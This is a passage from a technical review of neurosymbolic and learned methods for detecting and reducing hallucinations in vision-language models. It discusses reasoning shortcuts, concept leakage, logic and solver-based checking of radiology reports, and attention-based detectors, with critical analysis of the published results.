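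The problem is more worrying in driving. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a model can label every pedestrian as a red light and still stop correctly every time, even though its explanation contains a hallucination. Marconato and colleagues describe the danger of reusing the same symbols in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

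### How often do models learn shortcuts?

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of symbolic system on three-digit XOR until they had 30 accurate models of each kind. The training data included all eight combinations of digits, and the inputs were the true digits rather than pictures of them. Every model still learned a shortcut, even though poor vision could not cause errors.

When the researchers made the systems process each digit separately, none reached correct answers from misread digits. If one shared component reads every digit, the only way it can confuse 0 and 1 is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, which gives wrong answers on three digits. The same remedy would fail on four digits, because swapping them all still gives correct answers.

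It also fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. In another test, the models learned to add two digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd digits. One system that read the digits separately had an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits.

Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model. rsbench, the benchmark suite that supplied VLC's images, includes a tool that counts how many ways of reading the symbols fit all the training answers. For three-digit XOR with all eight combinations in the training data, Bortolotti and colleagues report 24, which is the six possible orders of the three digits times the four ways to flip none or two of them. With a single training example, the count is 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries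 like these in the rules.

### rsbench: scoring the symbols as well as the answers

rsbench also scores the symbols a model reads. Bortolotti and colleagues used it to test five types of model on computer-generated traffic scenes. They then changed the traffic rules to let a vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Model | Answers | Symbols | Answers under the new rules |
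|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (probabilistic logic) | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Ordinary neural network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Network using CLIP | 90% | 43% | 81% |

The two logic systems answered well despite reading the symbols poorly, and their scores fell by 18 and 10 points when the rules changed. But the models in the table that read symbols better did not consistently lose fewer points. The concept bottleneck model, which had some symbol labels in training, read symbols best and lost 15 points, while the network using CLIP read them worst and lost 9. The symbol scores for the last two models are less reliable, because those models don't output symbols and the researchers had to infer them from internal activity.

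This shift changes the rule but not how the images look, so it tests whether the symbols are good enough to reuse, not how well the models read unfamiliar images.

### When a VLM supplies the concept labels

A concept bottleneck model predicts only from scores for named concepts, such as "red" and "round" for an apple. One network computes the scores, and a simple layer, usually a weighted sum, turns them into an answer. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any wrong scores. The original design needs people to label the concepts in the training images, so several newer versions get the labels from a VLM.

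Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether this lowers the quality of the concepts. They used three collections that already had reference labels:

- Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for shape, colour and similar properties. The task is to detect a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as hair colour and glasses. The task is to predict the gender label.
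- CUB has photographs of birds with 112 concepts, such as bill shape. The task is to choose among 200 species.

They first compared the VLMs' labels with the reference labels. Each cell shows average precision and recall.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

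Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects described in text, labelled birds very well and simple coloured shapes badly. Debole and colleagues suggest that the synthetic scenes are out of distribution for these models, even though the models must have seen plenty of colours and shapes in training. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the 42 concepts in Shapes3d are the possible values of five properties, so guessing would score lower there than on yes/no concepts. The researchers also didn't test the same colours and shapes in ordinary photographs.

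The next table shows results for complete models. Each cell gives the task F1 score, a concept score and a leakage score, all from 0 to 1.

| Model | Labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | People or dataset | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| Simple VLM version | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
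| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

The concept score measures how well a model ranks images that show a concept above those that don't. A later paper from the same group reports higher values for the same systems, so these scores are best used only to compare the models in the table.

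LF-CBM nearly matched the standard model's task score on Shapes3d and CUB and beat it on CelebA, but its concepts were far worse on all three datasets. A user who read its explanations would often see a correct answer explained by concepts that the image doesn't show.

### Leakage: scores that carry more than their names

One way a model can answer correctly from such bad concepts is leakage, in which a concept's score contains information that its name doesn't cover. A score is a number, so small differences in it can encode something else as well. Debole and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team visible in the picture, because the team helps the model predict "male".

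Their test for leakage ranks the concepts by how closely their true labels are related to the answer, starting with the least related. It then trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on. One classifier uses the true labels and the other uses the model's scores. If the scores do better, they must contain something extra. The leakage score is

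average lead of the model's scores (counting any deficit as zero) ÷ (1 − average F1 with the true labels)

Suppose there are three concepts, and a classifier given the true labels for one, two and then all three has F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With the model's scores in place of the true labels, the F1 scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average increase is 0.4 ÷ 3, or 0.13, and the average F1 with the true labels is 0.67, so leakage is 0.13 ÷ (1 − 0.67), or 0.4.

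Human labels don't prevent leakage, as the standard model's leakage score of 0.41 on CelebA shows. A low leakage score doesn't guarantee good concepts either. On CUB, LF-CBM had almost no leakage and poor concepts but still identified birds about as well as the standard model. A hundred inaccurate concept scores can together contain enough information to identify a bird. The leakage test measures only information beyond what the true labels provide, and on CUB those labels already give a lot of information about the species.

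VLC passes only "yes" or "no" to the rules, which leaves less room for hidden information. This doesn't prevent shortcuts, since the flipped digits were also plain zeros and ones.

A model that learns its rules as well as its symbols can get both wrong and still answer correctly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, found that existing remedies often fail in this setting, even when combined.

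VLC and Vision-Language Programs use a VLM to read symbols without training it on the answers. This avoids the usual cause of shortcuts, but the VLM can still misread images. Stein and colleagues compared a system trained on answers with a prompted model, using a question about coloured solids. The trained system labelled a large blue sphere "small" but still answered correctly. The prompted model read the sphere correctly but misjudged the size of a cube and answered incorrectly.

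### Labelling some of the symbols

The most direct remedy is to train the model on correct symbols. Marconato and colleagues tried this with DeepProbLog on real driving photographs labeled for 21 concepts. The F1 score for the concepts rose from 39.4% to 60.5%, while the score for the driving decisions fell slightly, from 71.4% to 68.2%. The model still recognized the concepts poorly, which may be partly because some of the labels needed for left turns were wrong.

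Labels are also not always enough on their own. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, adding digit labels left two of the three systems with concept scores below 1%. Those two scores rose to 88% and 99% when training also encouraged the systems to use all the digits equally often.

A newer method, described in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), uses only 340 labelled images. It starts with 40 and adds 60 in each of five rounds. It estimates the concepts in a new image from labelled images that a vision model represents similarly. The table compares the method with the VLM-labelled model with the best concepts and with a standard model trained on all the labels. Each cell shows the F1 scores for concepts and for the task.

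| Images | Share labelled | VLM labels only | 340 labelled images | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 57% / 96% | 91% / 99% | 99% / 99% |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 58% / 99% | 69% / 98% | 77% / 96% |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 42% / 57% | 67% / 67% | 65% / 68% |
| CUB | 7.0% | 79% / 60% | 82% / 80% | 86% / 69% |

Concept accuracy improved on all four collections, and the task score fell on only one, by a point. This is good evidence that a few hundred labels can make symbols more accurate with little loss in task score. The labels may matter more than the method, because a much simpler classifier trained on the same vision features did about as well in two of eight comparisons. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold on images unlike those used in training.

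In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which also uses very few labels, the model compares each image with a handful of labelled examples of each concept. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, this prevented shortcuts on arithmetic and logic tasks but not on the real driving photographs. Full concept labels succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

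### Several tasks that share the same symbols

A second task can rule out readings that fit the first. Suppose a model learns addition from two examples: pictures of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If it also has to give the products, this reading fails, because it gives 3 × 6 = 18 for the first pair and the correct product is 20.

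A model that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum, 9, and the product, 20, so the overview isn't quite right that only the true reading then remains. Ruling out the swap would take another example that pairs 4 or 5 with a different digit.

In Marconato and colleagues' experiment, three systems learned from a few pairs of digits. Their concept scores were about 0% when they learned only addition, 38% to 78% with only multiplication, and 98% to 99.8% with both. This approach doesn't require anyone to label the digits, but the second task has to be well chosen, and most real problems don't have one as convenient as multiplication.

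### Reporting doubt about symbols

If the training data can't determine which reading is right, a model's probabilities could at least reflect that uncertainty. For example, in two-digit XOR, a picture of 1 and 0 can be read as "1, 0" or "0, 1". Both readings give the correct answer, 1, so the model should give each a probability of 50%.

Most symbolic systems can't do this, because they estimate each digit's probability independently. Giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 also gives "1, 1" and "0, 0" a probability of 25% each, and both lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the model to assign high probability to one reading. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that models which treat symbols as independent can't represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them.

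An alternative called bears trains five to ten readers that all answer well and encourages them to read the symbols differently. If they disagree on a symbol, that symbol is doubtful. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model that fills in the symbols step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. The overview reports that this model matches or beats bears on how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and on reading symbols in shifted data.

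Neither method identifies which reading is true, but they can turn a confident false statement into an uncertain one and show people which symbols to label next. They also lower coverage, since a rule can support few conclusions from a symbol that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

### What to measure before claiming fewer hallucinations

Higher task accuracy can't show that a model hallucinates less, and neither can a higher F1 score for symbols, because F1 combines invented symbols with missed ones. Suppose 80 test images contain a red light. One model reports 50 red lights, 40 of them real, and another reports 100, 70 of them real. The second model has the higher F1 score (78% compared with 62%), but it reports 30 red lights that aren't there, compared with 10 for the first.

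A fair test would therefore use reliable labels for the symbols in the test images and count false reports and omissions separately. It would also ask the same VLM about the same facts without the symbolic layer, since otherwise any improvement might come from a better model or extra labels. It would test both systems on familiar and unfamiliar images, including some on which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. For a model trained on rows of four digits, rows of five would be a good choice for this, but rows of six would not.

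## Checking written descriptions with logic

VLMs often produce free text, such as a caption or a radiology report, and no simple rule can compute a whole paragraph from a list of symbols. Logic can still help if the VLM writes its description as usual and a separate system then tests its claims. The checkers in this section start from finished text, unlike object checkers that work during generation.

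### From a paragraph to single claims

Most of these checkers follow similar steps, and *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) includes a typical version. A language model splits a caption into short claims, so "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three. A VLM then receives the image and one claim at a time, with the question "True or False?" The system scores each claim from the probabilities of the two answers:

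hallucination score = −log(p_true − p_false)

A claim with probabilities of 0.9 for "true" and 0.1 for "false" scores 0.22, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 2.3. If "false" is at least as likely as "true", the system replaces the difference between the two probabilities with a tiny positive number, which makes the score very high. The system keeps the claims that score below a threshold, and a language model rewrites the caption without the others.

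Other checkers turn each claim into a follow-up question, a logical predicate or a short program. Some also use more than two labels. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) labels a claim "neutral" if the image neither supports nor contradicts it. The whole description counts as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, and as supported only if all its important claims are supported.

Splitting the text can itself cause errors. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) lists phrases that name an object without asserting that it is in the image, such as "a bench for people to sit on" and "waiting for the train". A checker that treats every noun as a claim could remove these phrases from a correct caption because it finds no people or train.

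### Consistency, entailment and grounding

Suppose a chest X-ray report contains the statements "pleural effusion is present" and "no fluid is seen". A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung. If E stands for effusion and F for visible fluid, the two claims are

E and not F

A description might say that an effusion is present (E) but deny a second finding (F). A checker with the rule "if E, then F" can prove, without using the image, that these claims contradict each other. Without that rule, E and F are unrelated symbols, and the checker can't detect the contradiction. The proof doesn't show which claim is wrong, so a checker that always deleted the effusion claim would sometimes delete a true statement.

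Suppose the X-ray shows a healthy chest, but the VLM's report describes a blunted costophrenic angle and gives a diagnosis of pleural effusion. The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, and fluid can blunt it. The two claims are consistent, and the diagnosis follows from the finding if there is a rule linking blunting to effusion. The report therefore passes both logical tests, even though both claims are hallucinated.

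| Property | Meaning | Can logic alone establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | All the claims can be true together | Yes, given the rules |
| Entailment | If the findings are true, the diagnosis must be true | Yes, given the rules |
| Grounding | The image supports the claim | No |

Contradictions like the one in the first report are a practical concern. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of "lungs are clear" directly after a description of a large pleural effusion. A checker should look for contradictions before it tests a diagnosis, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

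### LogicCheckGPT: asking about the same object in two directions

In *Logical Closed Loop*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) expected a VLM to describe real objects more consistently than invented ones, so they used consistency to find the invented ones. In their example, a VLM mentions a banana, which is in the picture, and an apple, which isn't. It describes the apple as red, but when asked which objects are red, it doesn't mention the apple. When asked what is on the table, it does mention the banana.

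LogicCheckGPT automatically tests whether a VLM's answers about an object are consistent. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects from the VLM's reply, and the VLM describes each one in more detail. GPT-3.5 then turns each attribute into a question, such as "Which objects in the image are red?", and checks whether the VLM's answer includes the original object.

score = answers that include the object ÷ questions asked

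If the apple appears in one of five answers, its score is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would remove the apple from the reply.

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested four early VLMs on 300 of POPE's adversarial questions. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply the following numbers of errors before and after checking.

| Model | Accuracy | Objects invented (of 150 absent) | Objects missed (of 150 present) |
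|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% → 82.0% | 147 → 29 | 1 → 25 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7% → 82.7% | 61 → 10 | 21 → 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% → 90.0% | 40 → 9 | 10 → 21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7% → 89.0% | 20 → 4 | 20 → 29 |

The checker removed about four-fifths of the invented objects in every model, but it also made every model miss more real ones. Accuracy improved the most for mPLUG-Owl, which had answered yes to almost everything. A higher threshold removes more real objects, and the best threshold differed between models.

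A simpler method, SelfCheckGPT, samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. LogicCheckGPT was 15 points more accurate than SelfCheckGPT with mPLUG-Owl and 10 points more accurate with MiniGPT-4. With the two stronger models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, the difference was only 1.3 points, or four questions out of 300, so linking the questions logically added little.

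*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) uses an even shorter test. If a caption mentions a potted plant, the system asks the same VLM whether there is one in the image, and a "no" suggests the caption is wrong. In a manual check of 100 such questions for each of two LLaVA models, a "no" was a reliable sign of hallucination. But a "yes" is less informative when the same expectation influences both the caption and the answer, as with Vo and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about altered images.

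### When a model repeats the same mistake

Radiology provides a direct test of how often consistent answers are wrong. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 questions about medical images, asking each model every question 15 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups using base-10 logarithms. Low entropy means that most answers agree. The strictest filter kept questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less, so a question could pass even if nine answers shared one meaning and the other six shared a different one.

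GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% on all the questions to 76% on the 334 that passed this filter, but the filter discarded more than half of the questions.

The filter worked much worse on questions about abnormalities. GPT-4.1 answered 12.8% of these correctly overall, but only three of the 31 that passed the filter (9.7%). The sample is small, but it shows that a model can be consistent about abnormalities it can't recognise.

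In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in language models that answered questions without images. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most likely reply. A detector based on agreement identified these errors no better than chance, or only slightly better, which is almost true by definition. More worryingly, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

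A different model may not share these mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding information from a second model also made such errors easier to detect. These findings support using an independent checker, at least for text. The results of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* suggest that two VLMs may have more errors in common.

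### Does the diagnosis follow from the findings?

Radiology reports are well suited to a test of entailment because they usually have a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression section, which gives the diagnosis. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to test whether the Impression follows from the Findings. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true.

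GPT-5.2 turned clinical guidelines into logical rules, and clinicians corrected the rules. For each new report, a smaller language model converts the findings into a list of true and false values. It marks an item true only if the findings clearly affirm it, so anything the report doesn't mention is marked false. Simple text matching then extracts the diagnoses from the report's Impression section.

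To test a diagnosis, the solver Z3 receives

findings AND rules AND NOT diagnosis

The solver tests a diagnosis by checking whether the findings, the medical rules and the claim that the diagnosis is false can all be true together. If they can't, the diagnosis follows from the findings and passes. For example, "blunted angle", "a blunted angle means effusion" and "no effusion" contradict each other, so a diagnosis of effusion passes. If the findings contain no evidence of fluid, the statements can all be true and the diagnosis fails. The solver can also identify diagnoses that follow from the findings but are missing from the Impression.

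Singh and colleagues tested seven VLMs on chest X-rays. The table shows four of them, with averages across the image collections.

| Model | Stated diagnoses that followed from the findings | Diagnoses implied by the findings that the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 43% |
| MedGemma-27B | 79% | 71% |
| Lingshu-7B | 53% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 47% | 20% |

These are the reported precision and recall. Singh and colleagues emphasise soundness, which they define as the share of stated diagnoses that follow from the findings. By that definition, soundness should equal precision here, but the reported values are much higher (96% even for LLaVA-Vicuna-7B). The calculation probably also counts diagnoses that the model correctly left out.

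The researchers then removed every unsupported diagnosis and compared the remaining ones with the labels in two collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. In all 14 combinations of model and collection, precision rose by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points and recall fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points. On CheXpert, recall fell by more than precision rose for five of the seven models.

On CheXpert, the filter raised MedGemma-27B's precision by only 0.2 points and lowered its recall by 6.0, so the diagnoses it removed must have been correct nearly as often as those it kept. The filter can remove a correct diagnosis if the VLM didn't write down the evidence for it, or if the translation into logic missed that evidence.

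Singh and colleagues consider the lower recall acceptable because it comes with fewer false diagnoses, and a false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary procedures. But whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on the disease, since missing a collapsed lung could be more dangerous than ordering another scan.

They also had experts check 100 translations into logic, and the experts found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The solver's guarantee holds only if the translations, the clinical rules and the findings are correct. Singh and colleagues leave radiologists to check the findings against the image, so their system would accept the invented blunted angle and the effusion that follows from it.

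### Pelican: programs that inspect the image

To test grounding, a checker needs evidence from the image. Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran (2024), in *Pelican*, combined logic with visual tools. Suppose a VLM describes a black dog on the left and a brown dog on the right. Pelican turns this into predicates such as

Exists(dog)

Position(dog, left)

Color(dog_left, black)

Naming the dog "dog_left" ensures that later steps test the colour of the correct dog. Object detectors produce a table of the objects they find and their locations in the image. A language model then writes Python programs that use the table and can call other tools, such as a VLM that answers questions about part of the image. Finally, a language model weighs the answers to decide whether the original claim is correct, and rewrites it if necessary.

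Sahu and colleagues tested Pelican on 96 questions from a hallucination benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pelican reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 74% to 50% for mPLUG-Owl, but only from 41% to 38% for LLaVA-1.6, the strongest of the five models. LLaVA-1.6's overall score, which also reflects how informative its answers are, fell from 3.24 to 3.04 out of 6.

On a second benchmark, the programs raised LLaVA-1.6's scores from 155 to 172 on counting and from 138 to 178 on position, out of 200 each. They lowered its scores on colour and the existence of objects by 10 points each. Programs are well suited to counting and comparing locations, but they still rely on visual tools to recognise an object or its colour. Pelican's question-answering tool was also LLaVA-1.6, so in this test the checker shared some of the model's weaknesses.

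### Checking findings against an X-ray

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) adapts Pelican's approach to chest X-rays. It replaces the object detectors with an image classifier trained to recognise 14 labels, including pleural effusion, medical devices and "No Finding". A language model writes a program that looks up each claim in the classifier's results, and a second language model rewrites the report.

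In one example, a report mentions a prominent pleural effusion and a chest tube on the right. The classifier detected no effusion, so the program rejected that claim. It did not assess the effusion's prominence or the tube's location because the table doesn't cover these details. "Underlying lung disease" isn't one of the labels, so the program used an improvised rule that counted it as present if the classifier had detected any of six lung problems. Unlike the rules in Singh and colleagues' system, this rule was not checked by clinicians.

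On 4,145 test images, CheXPoT raised the precision of reports from MedGemma-4B from 19.2% to 46.8%, and recall also rose, from 28.5% to 52.4%. But more than half of the reference labels were "No Finding", which the original reports rarely matched. The published figures make it possible to calculate approximate results for the other 13 labels:

| Result for 13 labels | Before checking | After checking |
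|---|---|---|
| False labels | 6,900 | 3,100 |
| Correct labels | 1,200 | 910 |
| Precision | 15% | 22% |
| Recall | 45% | 34% |

CheXPoT removed more than half of the false labels, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. The losses were larger for some serious conditions. Recall fell from 44% to 22% for pleural effusion and from 32% to 15% for pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Comparing CheXPoT's results with the classifier's own predictions would show whether the programs and the VLM's report add anything useful to those predictions.

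Even with good image evidence, a checker has to interpret the report correctly. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) gave two checkers the same reports and image-classifier scores for nine findings. They paired each report once with scores that agreed with it and once with scores that didn't, so a checker using the text alone could be right only half the time.

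A small language model trained for the task classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. Both did well when a report omitted or denied a high-scoring finding, but the rules were right only 65% of the time when the report used uncertain wording, such as "possible effusion". So fixed rules can fail when turning language into symbols, before any reasoning begins.

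These results measure agreement with the classifier, which may be wrong. If the classifier gives effusion a high score on a healthy X-ray, a checker that relies on that score will accept an invented effusion and flag a correct report.

### Tests on unusual images

None of these experiments tested whether a checker helps more or less on OOD images than on matched familiar ones. LogicCheckGPT's main test used ordinary photographs, Singh and colleagues used standard X-ray collections, and Guo and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on images from the same collection.

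*Combating Multimodal LLM Hallucination via Bottom-Up Holistic Reasoning* (Wu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an OOD test because it uses WHOOPS!, a set of images that defy common sense. In its system, a VLM lists the objects, attributes and relations relevant to a question, and visual tools check the list. The system also corrects questions that conflict with the image and searches the web to check claims about general knowledge.

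LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about WHOOPS! images rose from 47.3% to 54.5%, and GPT-4V's rose from 64.8% to 69.9%, so checking can help on strange images. But the scores reflect all kinds of error and all parts of the system, so they don't show how much the visual checks reduced hallucination.

The visual tools may also be less reliable in unusual scenes. Sahu and colleagues found that Pelican's main detector, YOLO, often missed objects outside their normal context. If YOLO can recognise a type of object but doesn't find one in the image, Pelican treats it as absent. Pelican could therefore remove a VLM's correct mention of a train in an office, like the one in ORIC.

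## Learned checkers that flag unsupported objects

Several recent systems estimate whether the image supports an object the VLM has just named, using the model's internal activity or its answers to simple questions instead of rules or an object detector. They are a useful comparison for symbolic methods because if a small classifier removes as many invented objects and keeps as many real ones as a symbolic method does, the rules add little.

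### Verifier-Guided Decoding: going back a word

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, built a verifier that works while the VLM is still writing. Their method, Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD), takes three steps each time the VLM names an object:

1. It records how much attention each attention unit, or head, gives to the image and to the first token of the input. It adds three measures of the model's confidence in the word. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this makes 2,051 numbers.
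2. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1.
3. If the risk is no higher than a threshold, the word stays. Otherwise VGD deletes the word, blocks it and its synonyms, and has the VLM continue from the text before it.

The risk formula is an ordinary logistic regression:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₅₁x₂₀₅₁))

If the VLM writes "A man sits on a bench next to a bicycle" and the bicycle is rated high-risk, VGD returns to "next to a", and the VLM has to finish the sentence without "bicycle" or "bike".

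Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on more than 4,000 object mentions in captions of COCO photographs, using CHAIR to label each object as real or invented. The VLM itself doesn't change.

Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's confidence alone reached 0.70 and its average attention to the image 0.81, while the full set of weighted numbers reached 0.935. Averaging loses information because attention heads react in opposite ways. When the model invents an object, attention to the first token rises in 455 heads and falls in 569.

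The main test used AMBER, a benchmark that measures both invented objects and coverage, the share of an image's labelled objects that the description mentions. With a threshold chosen to keep 90% of real mentions in the COCO calibration data, VGD cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions that were invented from 7.8% to 4.4%, while coverage fell only from 51.0% to 50.8%. On COCO, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 34.8%, and the average caption stayed at about 101 words.

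The other two models lost more coverage. Shikra's fell from 51.1% to 47.4%. On Qwen2-VL, VGD cut the invented share from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage fell from 68.4% to 55.6%, a loss of almost a fifth. A stricter threshold lowered Qwen2-VL's coverage to 40.4% but its invented share only to 1.8%, so nearly all the additional objects it removed were real.

Yang and colleagues also applied the LLaVA verifier, without refitting it, to 4,500 photographs from NoCaps. The share of captions naming an object that people had confirmed was absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%, a cut of 11%, compared with 30% on COCO. The less familiar objects in NoCaps may explain the smaller effect, but the captions were also much shorter, at 12 words, and the two tests count errors differently.

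### CLOSE: asking about each object separately

VGD needs labelled examples, but *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) does not. When the VLM names an object, the system shows it the image again without the caption and asks, for example, "Is there a bicycle in this image?" The VLMs answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated.

A fixed cutoff on the probability of "yes" doesn't work across models. To refuse 35% of object mentions, the cutoff would have to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE therefore ranks mentions by risk. It keeps a memory of earlier mentions, starting with those from 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and refuses a new mention if its risk is among the highest 20%, or whatever share the user chooses. With 1,000 mentions in memory and a 20% refusal rate, the cutoff is roughly the 200th-highest risk. CLOSE updates the cutoff every ten images.

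The question misses invented objects for which the model also answers yes, so CLOSE adds a small classifier of the model's internal activity. Four signals provide its training labels:

- how little the activity changes when a plain grey image replaces the real one
- how unusual the activity is compared with earlier mentions
- how far the visual information has faded since the caption began
- how undecided the model was about the next word

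The system treats the most suspicious 12.5% of mentions as invented and the least suspicious 50% as real, and leaves out the rest. In the final risk, the question has a weight of 0.7 and the classifier has a weight of 0.3.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photographs.

| Share refused | Invented objects | Real objects | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
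| None | 431 | 1,232 | 50.0% |
| 20% | 183 | 1,198 | 29.2% |
| 30% | 92 | 1,103 | 16.2% |
| 40% | 35 | 970 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 826 | 3.6% |

Refusals become less useful as the refusal rate rises. Refusing 20% removed 248 invented objects, with a net loss of 34 real ones. Going from 40% to 50% removed only 16 more invented objects and lost another 144 real ones.

Most of the benefit comes from the question. At a refusal rate of 20%, the question alone left 210 invented objects and 1,176 real ones, so the classifier improved both figures only slightly.

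At 30%, CLOSE removed 79% of the invented objects and about 10% of the real ones. LogicCheckGPT's linked questions removed 78% of LLaVA-1.5's invented objects and 8% of the real ones it had found. The comparison is rough because LogicCheckGPT was tested on yes/no questions and CLOSE on captions, but it gives no sign that the logical links help much in checking whether an object exists.

Blocking a word can also shift the error to another word. After CLOSE blocked "bowl", LLaVA wrote "bowel". CLOSE has a table of such substitutes, but it can catch only the kinds of object on its list. In a test on 500 AMBER images, checking only the benchmark's official objects raised the number of other invented objects from 153 to 210. A much larger word list cut the total number of invented objects from 312 to 9, but it also removed 24% of the real ones.

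CLOSE controls how often it refuses, but this does not control how often it is wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 objects named in unfamiliar images are invented. A refusal rate of 20% then leaves at least 20 invented objects, however good the ranking is. If only five of the 100 are invented, at least 15 of the 20 refused objects are real.

### Detectors that mostly measure word position

The simplest internal signal needs no training or extra questions. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, presented it at the CVPR conference in 2026. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is the attention that an object word gives to the earlier words of the reply:

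PAS = the sum of attention to all earlier reply words, averaged over the heads in one layer

A high score suggests that the model inferred the object from its own text. If the model gives 60% of its attention to earlier words when it writes "bottle" and 20% when it writes "cup", the bottle is more likely to be unsupported. The average AUROC was 0.85 across three older VLMs and two collections of photographs. In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) lists medical imaging and remote sensing among the uses Los Alamos has in mind.

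PAS could flag invented objects well just by tracking a word's position in the caption. A word near the end has more earlier words to attend to, so its score tends to be higher whether or not the object is real. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that invented objects also tend to come late.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with seven detectors and six VLMs on 5,000 COCO photographs. Position in the caption, used alone, had an average AUROC of 0.797, which rose to 0.805 when position was divided by the caption's length. The best detector, SVAR, which measures attention to the image, scored 0.813, and PAS scored 0.812.

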